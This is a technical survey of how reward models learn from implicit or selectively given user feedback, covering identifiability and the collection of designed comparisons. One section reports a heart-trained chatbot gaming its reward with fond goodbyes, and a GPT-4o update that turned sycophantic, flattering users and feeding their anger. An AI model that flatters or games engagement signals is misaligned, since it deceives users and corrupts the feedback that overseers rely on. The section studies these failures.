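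Answers that get reactions are not a representative sample, and the bias differs by type of feedback. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Developers mostly give feedback when something goes wrong. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect approval or annoyance in developers' next prompts, and it found annoyance in about 7% of turns and approval in about 1%. This produced 13 times as many signals as thumbs did. But the last answer in a conversation has no next prompt, so its propensity for this signal is zero, and satisfied users may well stop there.

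### Training on reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million chatbot answers, labelling those that users had marked with a heart 1 and all others 0. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. When they gave the reward model a large weight in training, the resulting chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live test.

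However, users leave a heart only if they like the answer and also bother to react, so a chatbot can get more hearts by making either more likely. Too much training on hearts produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so a farewell probably makes them more likely to react, even if they like the answer no better. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, which rarely get hearts. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the developers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

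OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, and says user feedback probably amplified it by favouring agreeable answers. Small live tests, which also relied partly on thumbs, had looked good. Weighting might not have prevented this, because a method that recovers users' reactions to every answer will still reward flattery if they enjoy reading it.

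### Four groups behind a copy

ImplicitRM, a method by Wang and colleagues, aims to separate whether a user likes an answer (Y\*) from whether the user is disposed to act on it (T). It uses the formula Y = Y\* × T, where Y is the observed action, such as copying. The two factors divide answers into four groups. A copied answer must be one that the user likes and is disposed to act on, while an uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three groups.

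One neural network estimates the chance y that users like an answer, and another estimates the chance t that they act. Both read the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

The other two groups have similar formulas. The table applies them to two pairs of estimates.

| Group | Recorded | Share of uncopied answers if y = 0.8 and t = 0.25 | Share if y = 0.4 and t = 0.5 |
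|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, disposed to act | Copy | 0% | 0% |
| Liked, not disposed to act | Nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Disliked, disposed to act | Nothing | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| Disliked, not disposed to act | Nothing | 18.75% | 37.5% |

Training alternates between two steps. The program uses the current networks to calculate the group probabilities, then holds those probabilities fixed and updates both networks to match them. With the first pair of estimates, the program treats an uncopied answer as 75% liked and 25% disliked when it updates the preference network, which later serves as the reward model.

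Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets and measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average label scores 0. The naive method treats every uncopied answer as disliked.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
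| Propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain propensity weighting scored below the naive method on HelpSteer, and doubly robust estimation scored below it on two of the three datasets. Both methods need examples of disliked answers to weight, but copies record only likes. The researchers therefore had to count uncopied answers as disliked, which mislabels every answer that a user liked but didn't copy. ImplicitRM led its best competitor by 0.03 to 0.05, much less than its lead over the naive method.

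The researchers simulated the copies by taking fully labelled data and hiding some of the labels. The label was an annotated helpfulness score for HelpSteer, a GPT-4 score for UltraFeedback, and the severity of possible harm for PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each score at its median into liked and disliked, then recorded a copy for a randomly chosen share of the liked answers. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of producing a copy, whether it answered a factual question or a casual remark, so the simulation leaves out the difference between tasks that motivates the method.

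It also made copies far more common than reactions usually are. Wang and colleagues varied the share of liked answers that led to a copy from 10% to 90%, and ImplicitRM's lead on UltraFeedback was largest at 10%. In Google's logs, only about 1.2% of liked answers would have received a thumb up, even if every rating had been a thumb up and the developers had liked only half the answers.

### Is the method unbiased?

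The paper proves that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective one would use if every true preference were known. The proof assumes the group probabilities are correct, but the program calculates them from the two networks it is training.

Suppose users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer. They might like 40% of these answers and copy half of those, or like 80% and copy a quarter of those. If the networks start from estimates of 80% for liking and 25% for copying a liked answer, the program estimates that users liked 75% of the uncopied answers. The updated estimate of liking is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, the same as before. If the networks start from 40% and 50%, the updated estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, also unchanged. More such answers would not show which explanation is right, because both imply the same rate of copying.

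The formulas also treat the two networks identically. If both start at 50%, both end at about 45%, since 0.447 × 0.447 is about 0.2. We could swap the estimate of acting with the estimate of reward and fit the data equally well.

Statisticians call this problem positive-unlabelled learning, in which the data contain confirmed positive cases and unlabelled cases that may be positive or negative. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the problem as ill-defined when the chance that a case is labelled is unknown.

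### Assumptions that separate liking from acting

A developer can estimate how often users act on answers they like from cases where they are known to have liked the answer. Suppose that users always like a coding answer when their next message confirms that it fixed the error. If they copy a quarter of these answers, and copy other coding answers they like equally often, then a copying rate of 20% for another kind of coding answer means that they like 80% of those. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls a set of such known positives an anchor set. When the chance of acting varies between tasks, the developer needs known positives for every task, and casual conversation offers few of them. People who report success may also copy more often than others.

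ImplicitRM may do well in simulation because the simulated data contain an anchor, a kind of answer that users nearly always like. If the chance of acting on a liked answer is constant, the copying rate for the anchor answers can be used to estimate that chance. These conditions are not guaranteed to hold in real chatbots.

Another option is to limit what the chance of acting can depend on. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on medical data, describes models in which the chance of a label depends on only some of the features that predict the outcome. A chatbot developer might assume that the chance of acting depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Under this assumption, if users copy one answer to a prompt 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, they like the first twice as often. The assumption alone does not determine how often they like each answer,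 which could be 80% and 40% or 40% and 20%.

The ratio is enough to choose between answers to the same prompt. Under this assumption, the raw copying rates already put the answers in the right order, and with plenty of data even the naive method would find that order. People's tendency to copy factual answers more than casual ones therefore need not mislead a chatbot about which answer to give. The assumption fails, and the order can be wrong, when something makes one answer to a prompt easier to react to than another, such as a tidy block of code or a fond goodbye.

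A developer can instead assume a particular shape for both the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that they act on one they like. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that the parameters are identifiable if each chance follows a logistic function with its own parameters. The assumed curve supplies the information missing from the feedback. Suppose copying rises with an answer's quality and levels off at 25%. If the chance of acting doesn't depend on quality, the logistic model implies that users like practically all of the best answers and act on a quarter of them. If users actually like only 80% of the best answers, the model is wrong, and the copying data may not reveal the error. The developer also needs some reason to decide which curve represents liking, because multiplying the two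 chances in either order gives the same result. ImplicitRM uses flexible networks that don't assume a restricted set of features or a simple logistic curve.

### Mistaken ratings and a clean sample

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) combines propensity weights with a correction for mistaken ratings. The researchers point out that users prefer to rate answers they feel strongly about. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a chatbot handles harmful requests. But the weights are only as accurate as the propensities, which depend on how strongly the user feels about answers she never rated.

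*CleanRM*, which shares authors with both ImplicitRM and CausalRM, is more explicit about what noisy feedback can reveal. It lets μ be the chance that a true like enters the record as a dislike, and ν the chance of the opposite error. Then

P(recorded like) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(true like) + ν.

If μ is 0.1, ν is 0.2 and the record shows 55% likes, the true share is (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50%. The formula also covers copying. If we count silence as a recorded dislike, ν is zero, 1 − μ is the chance of acting, and the right-hand side becomes the chance of liking times the chance of acting, as in ImplicitRM. Pan and colleagues state that when error rates vary between answers, they generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, and the same applies to the chance of acting.

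They therefore add clean ratings, for which the true preference is known, equal to 5% of the training data. A network learns error rates that make the corrected ratings resemble the clean ones for similar prompts and answers. They then train the reward model on a loss that allows for those errors. On HelpSteer, R² was −0.187 without any correction, 0.100 with one error rate for all answers, and 0.343 with a separate rate for each answer. The errors were again simulated, but this time their rates varied between answers.

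Clean ratings, which Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining from expert audits or repeated annotation, could identify an average preference, but it is less clear whose preference they represent. In one of their examples, an annotator chooses between a practical reply and an empathetic one. They treat the practical reply as truly better and count a choice of the empathetic one as noise. If a user values empathy more, correcting for this noise would remove the preference that a personal reward function should contain.

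### One reward for everyone

ImplicitRM has the same limitation, because its networks take the prompt and the answer as input but not the user's identity. It learns one reward function for all users, and differences in how readily they react can distort even that shared function.

Suppose Anna and Ben see the same answers equally often. Anna likes only terse answers and copies 50% of them. Ben likes only friendly ones and copies 5% of them. Together they copy terse answers 25% of the time and friendly answers 2.5% of the time. Their average chance of copying an answer they like is 27.5%. A developer who knew this average and divided both rates by it would estimate that 91% of readers like a terse answer and 9% like a friendly one, when the correct figure is 50% for each.

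The error arises because ImplicitRM assumes that liking and acting are independent given the prompt and the answer. For a terse answer, the reader who likes it is also the one who copies more, so the assumption fails in the pooled data even though it could hold for Anna and Ben separately. Training a separate network for each user would avoid this error, but at Google's rate of one thumb for every two people, the networks would have almost nothing to train on.

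### Choosing between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Unlike a copy, this choice always contains information about a less preferred answer. The new difficulty is that a user in a hurry may click on either one. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, where 0 means tossing a coin and 1 means choosing with care. They propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users choose the stronger model's answer with probability m on average, then

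P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (m − 1/2).

This product has the same ambiguity as liking and acting. A fully attentive user with m = 0.6 chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a user with η = 0.2 and m = 1. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that m is known and the same for every user. They suggest that a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts would be enough to estimate m. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and refitting how attentiveness varies across users. The developer then trains only on the comparisons of users who seem attentive.

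The tests used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and an existing reward model made the careful choices. After training on the most attentive 80% of users, the chatbot's answers beat the original model's 64% of the time, compared with 58% after training on everyone. In that test, the stronger model won 98% of careful comparisons. When both answers came from the same model, m was 0.5 and the attentiveness term dropped out of the formula. Filtering then made no difference, with a win rate of 59% either way, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have given 67%.

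The model can't distinguish a careful user with unusual taste from an inattentive one. Suppose m is 0.74 and Anna reads every answer closely, but she likes the weaker model's terse style and chooses the stronger model only 55% of the time. The formula gives her an attentiveness of 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.21, as if she chose at random in four comparisons out of five. If she chose the stronger model 40% of the time, her estimated attentiveness would be zero. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when m differs between them, but they mean users who ask about different topics. Anna could ask the same questions as everyone else and still have her feedback excluded from the training data.

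## The case for designed collection: what found data cannot identify

Anna, who chose the stronger model's answer only 55% of the time, might be careless or prefer terse answers. More choices of the same kind would not show which. The developer could find out by showing her pairs of answers from a single model that differ only in terseness. If she picks the terse one nine times out of ten, she is paying attention and prefers terse answers.

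Advocates of designed collection generalise from cases like this. Pooling and weighting fill the gaps in found data with assumptions about how tastes or propensities vary. A designer decides which questions people get, and so can collect the missing information instead of assuming it.

### Ideal points and a shared distance

Even with no selection at all, people may give too few comparisons. The clearest results on how many they must give come from the ideal-point model, which C. H. Coombs proposed in 1950. Each answer is a point with d coordinates, such as length and warmth. Each user has an ideal point u and prefers whichever answer is closer to it, so a user can want answers of medium length. The squared distance from an answer x to the ideal is

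(x − u)ᵀ M (x − u),

where M is a d × d table that records how much each quality counts and how the qualities interact. All users share M, on the theory that people agree about which answers are similar even when they disagree about which are good. Only the ideal points are personal.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, count how many comparisons it takes to learn everything. They begin with an idealised case in which users report the exact gap between the two squared distances. If we write v for −2Mu, the gap between answers x and x′ is

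xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + (x − x′) · v.

Each comparison is then one linear equation in M and v. The table M is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and each user's v has d. With K users, the average user must therefore give at least d + d(d + 1)/(2K) comparisons, on the order of d + d²/K. Canal and colleagues also construct a set of questions that achieves this minimum.

With ten qualities, a single user has to make 65 comparisons, while 55 users sharing the work make 11 each. Adding more users reduces each one's share of the comparisons needed to learn M almost to zero, but every user must still make at least ten, because only her own comparisons give information about her ideal point. The comparisons must also cover at least 66 different answers. For the embeddings of 4,096 numbers that reward models use, the same formulas require at least 4,096 comparisons from every user and about 8.4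 million different answers. A developer would therefore first have to find a much shorter description of the answers.

### When even infinitely many users are not enough

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that when each user gives only a few comparisons, adding more users cannot in general reveal the shared distance. If each user gives at most d comparisons and the answers are in general position, every possible M fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many users. General position here means that the differences between compared answers point in independent directions, unless the comparisons form a loop. Almost every finite set of points satisfies this condition.

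To prove this, we fix any wrong table M′ and consider one user. Each of her comparisons becomes a linear equation in the d numbers of v. There are at most d equations and their directions are independent, so some v′ solves them all. Each user has her own v, so the same step works for everyone. Each new user adds at most d equations and d new unknowns, so no equation is left over to test M′.

For example, suppose answer A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), where the first coordinate is length and the second is warmth. A user reports that B and C are each closer to her ideal than A by exactly 1 in squared distance. Length and warmth might count equally, with her ideal at (1, 1), or length might count four times as much as warmth, with her ideal at (0.625, 1). Both accounts fit the reported gaps exactly. Choices between two answers contain less information than exact gaps, so they can't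 distinguish the accounts either.

A designer can exploit an exception to the theorem by adding an answer D at (2, 0), so that A, B and D differ only in length. If length has weight m and the user's ideal length is t, moving from A to B changes the squared distance by m(1 − 2t), and moving from B to D changes it by m(3 − 2t). The difference between these changes is 2m, so the two comparisons are enough to determine the weight on length, whatever her ideal is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the steps from A to B and from B to D point in the same direction.

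Wang and colleagues extend this to groups of items that vary in only r ways. With enough users, r + 1 comparisons per user are enough within each group, and the developer can combine the groups to recover the full distance. A group that varies in only one way supplies one of the numbers in M, so ten qualities need at least 55 such groups. In simulations with 80 of these groups and noisy choices, two comparisons per user were enough for good results. The method still worked when the answers only roughly fitted their groups, but it can break down as the fit gets worse.

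This recovers the distance that users share, but not each user's ideal point. A user who compares only A, B and D reveals her ideal length but nothing about warmth. In general, even a developer who already knows M cannot locate a user's ideal point from fewer comparisons than there are dimensions.

The theorem also allows any ideal points, including ones that happen to correlate with the questions each user received. Random assignment makes that coincidence unlikely. Suppose each user makes one comparison, and a coin toss decides whether it is A with B or B with D. The average ideal length is then about the same in both groups, so the difference between their average gaps is again 2m. If users had picked their own pairs, those who like long answers might have compared the long ones, and the difference would no longer be 2m. One comparison per user can be enough to learn what users share if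 the developer controls who answers which question.

### Why a good fit cannot rule out selection

More comparisons make the data less sparse but do not solve the problem of unknown selection. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove a general version of what happened with the user's 125 ratings. For any fitted model in which the missing values influence what is missing, there is another model, in which data are missing at random, that fits exactly as well but makes different predictions for the missing values. Mathur and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, exactly one missing-at-random account fits any given record. That account need not be true, and many others fit too. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) concludes that goodness of fit cannot be used to choose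 between them, and recommends reporting how the conclusions change as the untestable assumptions vary.

Individual predictions can be wrong even when the population estimate is right. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, construct a case with three yes-or-no quantities, which we can read as three questions. Everyone is equally likely to hold either view on each question. A third of people answer all three, a third skip the last, and a third skip the last two. Of those who skip only the last question, 75% would have said yes to it, and of those who skip two, 25% would have. These differences cancel out, so the data look exactly as if people had skipped at random, and the population estimate of 50% is correct. But the prediction for each of these two groups is also 50%, when the true rates are 75% and 25%.

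### Information that breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to draw some answers at random and get the user to rate all of them. The two accounts of the 125 ratings disagree about the 875 answers she left unrated. She likes about 46% of them if she rates mainly what she likes, and 80% if she rates answers regardless of whether she likes them. Having her rate a random 100 of the 875 would measure the share she likes to within about 10 points, which is easily enough to tell the accounts apart. Showing her random answers but letting her decide which to rate would not do this, because her choice would be as selective as before.

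A developer who cannot require ratings may be able to change how often people give them. Statisticians use the term "instrument" for a variable that affects whether a value is observed but not the value itself. Suppose a chatbot adds a request for feedback to a random half of its answers. Without the request, a user gives a thumbs up to 10% of answers and a thumbs down to 2.5%. With it, the figures are 30% and 22.5%. Because the request was random, she likes the same share of answers in both halves, and the worst-case interval for that share narrows from 10–97.5% to 30–77.5%.

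To get a single number, the developer needs one more assumption. If the request raises her chance of rating by the same amount for liked and disliked answers, the extra ratings are a fair sample. Thumbs up and thumbs down each rise by 20 points, so under this assumption she likes half of the answers. If the request multiplied both chances by the same factor, the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down would stay the same and would not reveal the liked share. The request also fails as an instrument if it annoys her enough to change her opinion of the answer.

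A shadow variable is correlated with the preference but, once we know the preference, is unrelated to the decision to rate. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their reports, possibly because of what they thought of the child, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's view probably resembles the teacher's, and it is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion responds.

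For a chatbot, the shadow variable could be a language model's assessment of each conversation, which Chen and colleagues used to narrow their bounds. If the model classifies whether the user's problem was solved, the developer might see the following for the 1,000 answers.

| Answers | Number | Read as solved |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 100 | 80 |
| Thumbs down | 25 | 10 |
| Unrated | 875 | 510 |

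The language model labels 80% of liked answers and 40% of disliked ones as solved, compared with about 58% of unrated answers. Given the first two rates, the 58% implies that she likes about 46% of the unrated answers, or 400. Adding the 100 thumbs up gives 500, the correct total if she rates mainly what she likes. The language model was often wrong, but the estimate still holds as long as the model's error rates for liked and disliked answers are the same whether or not she rated them.

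Miao and colleagues show that a two-valued shadow variable always identifies a two-valued preference, because there are five unknowns and five independent equations. Such a variable is generally not enough for a preference with three levels. Chen and colleagues state that for ratings out of five stars, the readings must distinguish all five levels. When they don't, the method still gives an interval.

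The weak point is the assumption that the reading is unrelated to the decision to rate. Suppose users say less when they don't intend to rate, so that the language model recognises only 60% of the liked answers among the unrated ones. It would then read 430 unrated answers as solved, and the calculation would give 300 liked answers in total instead of 500. Chen and colleagues concede that the assumption can't be tested directly from the data. They advise prompting the language model to judge whether the answer was correct and the task complete, and keeping the user's history and demographics out of the reading, since these may predict who responds. They also let the analyst set a limit on how badly the assumption fails and compute the wider interval that results.

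### Prompts and answers as treatments

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the framework statisticians use for medical trials to these problems. The treatment is the prompt x with its two answers y and y′, and the outcome is the user's choice. Every user has a potential choice for every triple, including the triples she never sees. Training a reward model means learning to predict those unseen choices.

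Reward differences are identifiable from the data under three assumptions. Consistency requires that the recorded choice is the one the user would make for that triple. Unconfoundedness requires that the triples people receive are unrelated to their potential choices. Positivity requires that every triple has some chance of appearing. Under all three, the average recorded choice for a triple equals the average choice that would result if everyone judged it.

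Positivity cannot hold literally for text, because almost every possible answer is absent from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, determines the reward. The data then only need to include every combination of these features. Some combinations are rare, since complete answers are seldom short.

One experiment tested how rare combinations of qualities affect reward models, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored on several qualities. A simulated rater gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and following instructions a weight of ¾, and reward models were trained on 15,000 pairs without access to the scores. When the differences in the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training pairs, the model correctly predicted 69.3% of choices on similar new pairs and 64.5% on pairs where the qualities conflicted.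 At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell only slightly on similar new pairs, to 67.6%, but dropped to 57.8% on the conflicting pairs. This problem is realistic, since the correlation between the two qualities across the full dataset is 0.63.

Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts, because a user's purpose affects both what she asks and what she prefers, and the developer does not see that purpose. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained on their choices may predict that everybody who asks such a question wants jargon.

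To study this, the researchers used a dataset in which one group of prompts had judgements of helpfulness and the other had judgements of harmlessness. An earlier team had added synthetic labels so that every pair had both. The researchers could then vary how often a rater's prompt matched the rater's objective. They trained three designs on 30,000 examples each and gave all three the applicable objective as an input. The table shows the accuracy of the best design, which is designed to remove information about the objective from its summary of the text.

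| Training prompts that match the rater's objective | Accuracy on matching prompts | Accuracy on mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

An ordinary test would use matching prompts, on which the model seems to improve as the confounding gets worse, but on mismatched prompts its accuracy falls close to chance. None of the three designs compensated for a complete lack of overlap, and all scored between 53% and 55% in the last row. Using mismatched prompts for a tenth of the training examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence for designed collection, although the labels were partly synthetic and real users don't state their objectives.

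A developer learning a per-user reward function knows which choices are Anna's, so differences between her purposes and Ben's need not distort the model. But if Anna asks only about code, her row is missing a whole block, like the rows of the users who never rated poems, and filling that block with data from people who ask about medicine carries the same risk.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population ideal. Short of that, they recommend asking users to briefly explain their choices, querying them where the model is least certain, and generating pairs that differ in a single feature. Such pairs would directly separate truthfulness from instruction-following, but generating them requires a language model that can change one feature without changing the others.

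### Asking everyone the same questions

If all users judge some of the same pairs, their scales can be linked, which was impossible for the two raters with no items in common. Shared pairs also remove the confounding from self-written prompts. Anna and Ben face identical choices, so any systematic difference between their answers comes from them.

Common questions are less useful for learning about the subjects that matter to a particular person. A developer can put ten medical questions in the common set, but someone with a rare illness has views on answers that no common set will contain. People may also judge answers to other people's questions less well than answers to their own. And if everybody sees the same few pairs, the pairs may not vary in enough ways to identify the weights, even though every user's row is complete. A sensible compromise is to give each user a small common set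 that covers many qualities and spend the remaining questions on her own topics.

### Letting past answers choose the next question

An algorithm can use a user's earlier answers to choose each question and avoid asking what it can already predict. The data are then missing at random, as they are when a chatbot uses past ratings to decide what to show, and a likelihood-based fit stays valid. Morikawa and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Robins and Gill that also covers cases where the algorithm decides when to stop and where different users get different questions in different orders.

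Simple averages can still be wrong. Suppose that many users each like half of the answers in a certain style, and that the chatbot stops asking a user about the style after her first thumbs down. The average of the users' individual shares of thumbs up would be about 31%. We would get the correct 50% by pooling all the thumbs, as a likelihood fit for a common rate does.

The guarantee has two conditions that are easy to violate. The algorithm may use only recorded information, and the user must answer what it asks. If she skips a question because both answers annoy her, the data are again missing not at random. Even when both conditions hold, an algorithm that classifies her early on as disliking poems, and never asks about them again, will not correct that classification if it is wrong. Choosing a small share of questions at random keeps every propensity above zero and also provides a fair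 test set.

### Adding absolute judgements

Comparisons, however well designed, do not show whether a user likes either answer. They also leave the scale of rewards open if the noise can differ from answer to answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a paper from May 2026, give each answer an average reward r and a spread s, which reflects how much people disagree about it. The chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

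Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to every r.

Their remedy is to ask two further questions about single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. These anchor labels correspond to two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the shares of people who say yes to each, then

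s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, r is again 1 but s is 2, so the second answer is just as good on average but more divisive.

Anchors thus recover information that comparisons can't provide, however many are collected, but they have limits for learning individual values. The spread describes a population, and measuring it for one person would require her to judge the same answer several times. If Anna calls an answer excellent more readily than Ben does, anchors place each of them relative to a personal standard and don't show who likes it more. Anchors also don't correct for selection if users choose which answers to label. The evidence so far is indirect, because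 Fang and colleagues had no human anchor labels for their main datasets. They took the labels from existing reward models and from scores by language-model judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. Their gains show that the extra labels help train a reward model, but not that people can apply two thresholds consistently.

### The cost of asking

The obvious objection to designed collection is that people don't want to answer questions. Wang and colleagues, whose theorem shows how much a few comparisons leave undetermined, also note that more than a few queries can be expensive and tiring and may raise privacy concerns. According to *ResponseRank*, asking people how strongly they prefer an answer takes extra effort, and people find the strength of their preference hard to judge. Someone who has to rate an answer before continuing may click on anything, whereas a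 user who chooses to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least had something to express.

Careless ratings make the data less accurate, but they are usually easier to correct for than selective ones. Suppose a user must rate 100 random answers and tosses a coin for up to 30% of them. If 65% of her ratings are thumbs up, she likes between 65% and 71% of the answers, whereas her voluntary ratings allowed anything from 10% to 97.5%. At worst, the coin tosses raise the standard error from about 5 points to about 7, and more ratings reduce it. Habits such as always picking the first answer are more dangerous than coin tosses, but the developer can randomise the order and measure them. Boredom that depends on the topic is harder to correct for, because it can look like indifference.

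Designed collection can also use few questions, because a random sample only needs to be large enough to correct the self-chosen ratings. The sample doesn't have to be complete, either. If the user skips 20 of 100 sampled answers, the worst-case interval for the sample is 20 points wide, compared with 87.5 for the ratings she volunteered. Developers can also learn more from each choice. *ResponseRank* uses the time a person takes to choose, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. It compares times only within groups, such as one person's choices, because some people are faster than others. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% of the data.

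Users who opt out pose a harder problem. If those who dislike being asked questions turn them off, the developer has a well-designed sample of only the people who remain. The rows for those people improve, but the rows for users who opted out stay as sparse as before, and any shared basis the developer fits will mainly describe the tastes of people who tolerate questions.

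## The case for learning the population instead of the person

People who opt out of questions, or who answer two and leave, give a developer too little data to estimate their individual reward functions. Their answers can still help to show how values vary across users. Knowing that variation is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether a chatbot needs more than one style or estimating how many people a change of style would annoy. Advocates of this view accept that most users' rows in the feedback matrix will stay unknown, and try to learn the distribution that the rows come from.

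*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the idea with coins. Suppose we flip many coins twice each, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land once each way. If the coins had very different biases, more of them would land the same way twice, so almost all of them must be fair. Even a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair.

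### What a few answers per person determine

Suppose a chatbot offers users pairs of answers that differ only in length, and let p be the chance that a particular user picks the shorter one. Suppose also that the questions are equivalent, meaning that the same p applies to all of them and one choice doesn't affect the next. The chance that a random user picks the shorter answer k times in a row is then the average of p^k over the population, called the k-th moment of the distribution of p. With t answers per person, we can estimate the first t moments but learn nothing else about the distribution, because the probability of every possible set of t answers depends only on those moments.

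The table compares two populations. In the first, half of the users pick the shorter answer 25% of the time and the other half pick it 75% of the time. In the second, an eighth of the users always pick the shorter answer, an eighth never do, and the rest pick it 50% of the time.

| Answers per person | Always chose the shorter answer, first population | Always chose the shorter answer, second population |
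|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 16% | 17% |

The two populations have the same first three moments, so we could not distinguish them using three choices from each user, even with a billion users. With four choices from each, a few hundred users would be enough, because 21% of users in the first population would pick the shorter answer exactly twice, compared with 28% in the second.

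We would have to change the average user's p by 25 percentage points to turn one of these populations into the other. Tian and colleagues measure error this way. They prove that with t answers per person, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some population, however many people answer. With five answers, that is 5 percentage points. Their method searches for a distribution that matches the estimated moments, and its error is of order 1/t if there are enough people. The exact guarantee is too loose to help with a handful of answers. One part of it, π/t, is already 0.63 for five answers, while guessing that p is 0.5 for everybody gives an error of at most 0.5.

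*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s studied how ability varies among people who take a test with few questions. The obvious approach, treating each person's score as their true p, is inaccurate when t, the number of questions per person, is small. For example, if everyone answers four questions by tossing a coin, an eighth of them will give the same answer all four times and will be wrongly counted as people who never vary. The error shrinks only as 1/√t, and surveying more people doesn't reduce it. Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes all the scores together most probable, achieves the best possible rate of 1/t as long as t grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of people.

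### When answers reveal types of user

Users may instead fall into a few types, each with its own chance of saying yes to each question. The questions then don't have to be equivalent, but we still assume that a user's answers are independent given her type. With two types and two yes-or-no questions, there are five unknowns (the share of one type and four chances of saying yes) but only three independent frequencies in the data, so many mixtures fit. With a third question, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

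Having more independent frequencies than unknowns does not guarantee that only one mixture fits the data. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) cite a case with three types and four questions. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many mixtures fit the same data. They use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to prove that r types are identifiable from 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no answers per person, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is three answers for two types, five for four types and 15 for a hundred.

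The result holds for almost all mixtures. One exception is a pair of types that give the same answers to one of the three questions, because that question then doesn't distinguish them. The analyst also can't label the types from the data and must know how many there are. For example, an analyst who had three answers per person and assumed two types would find the 25% and 75% camps even if the data came from the second population in the table, which has three groups.

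### A distribution of scores for each answer

Researchers began building reward models that describe populations before they applied this theory to them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is. They prove that when there is hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. Their models give each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number.

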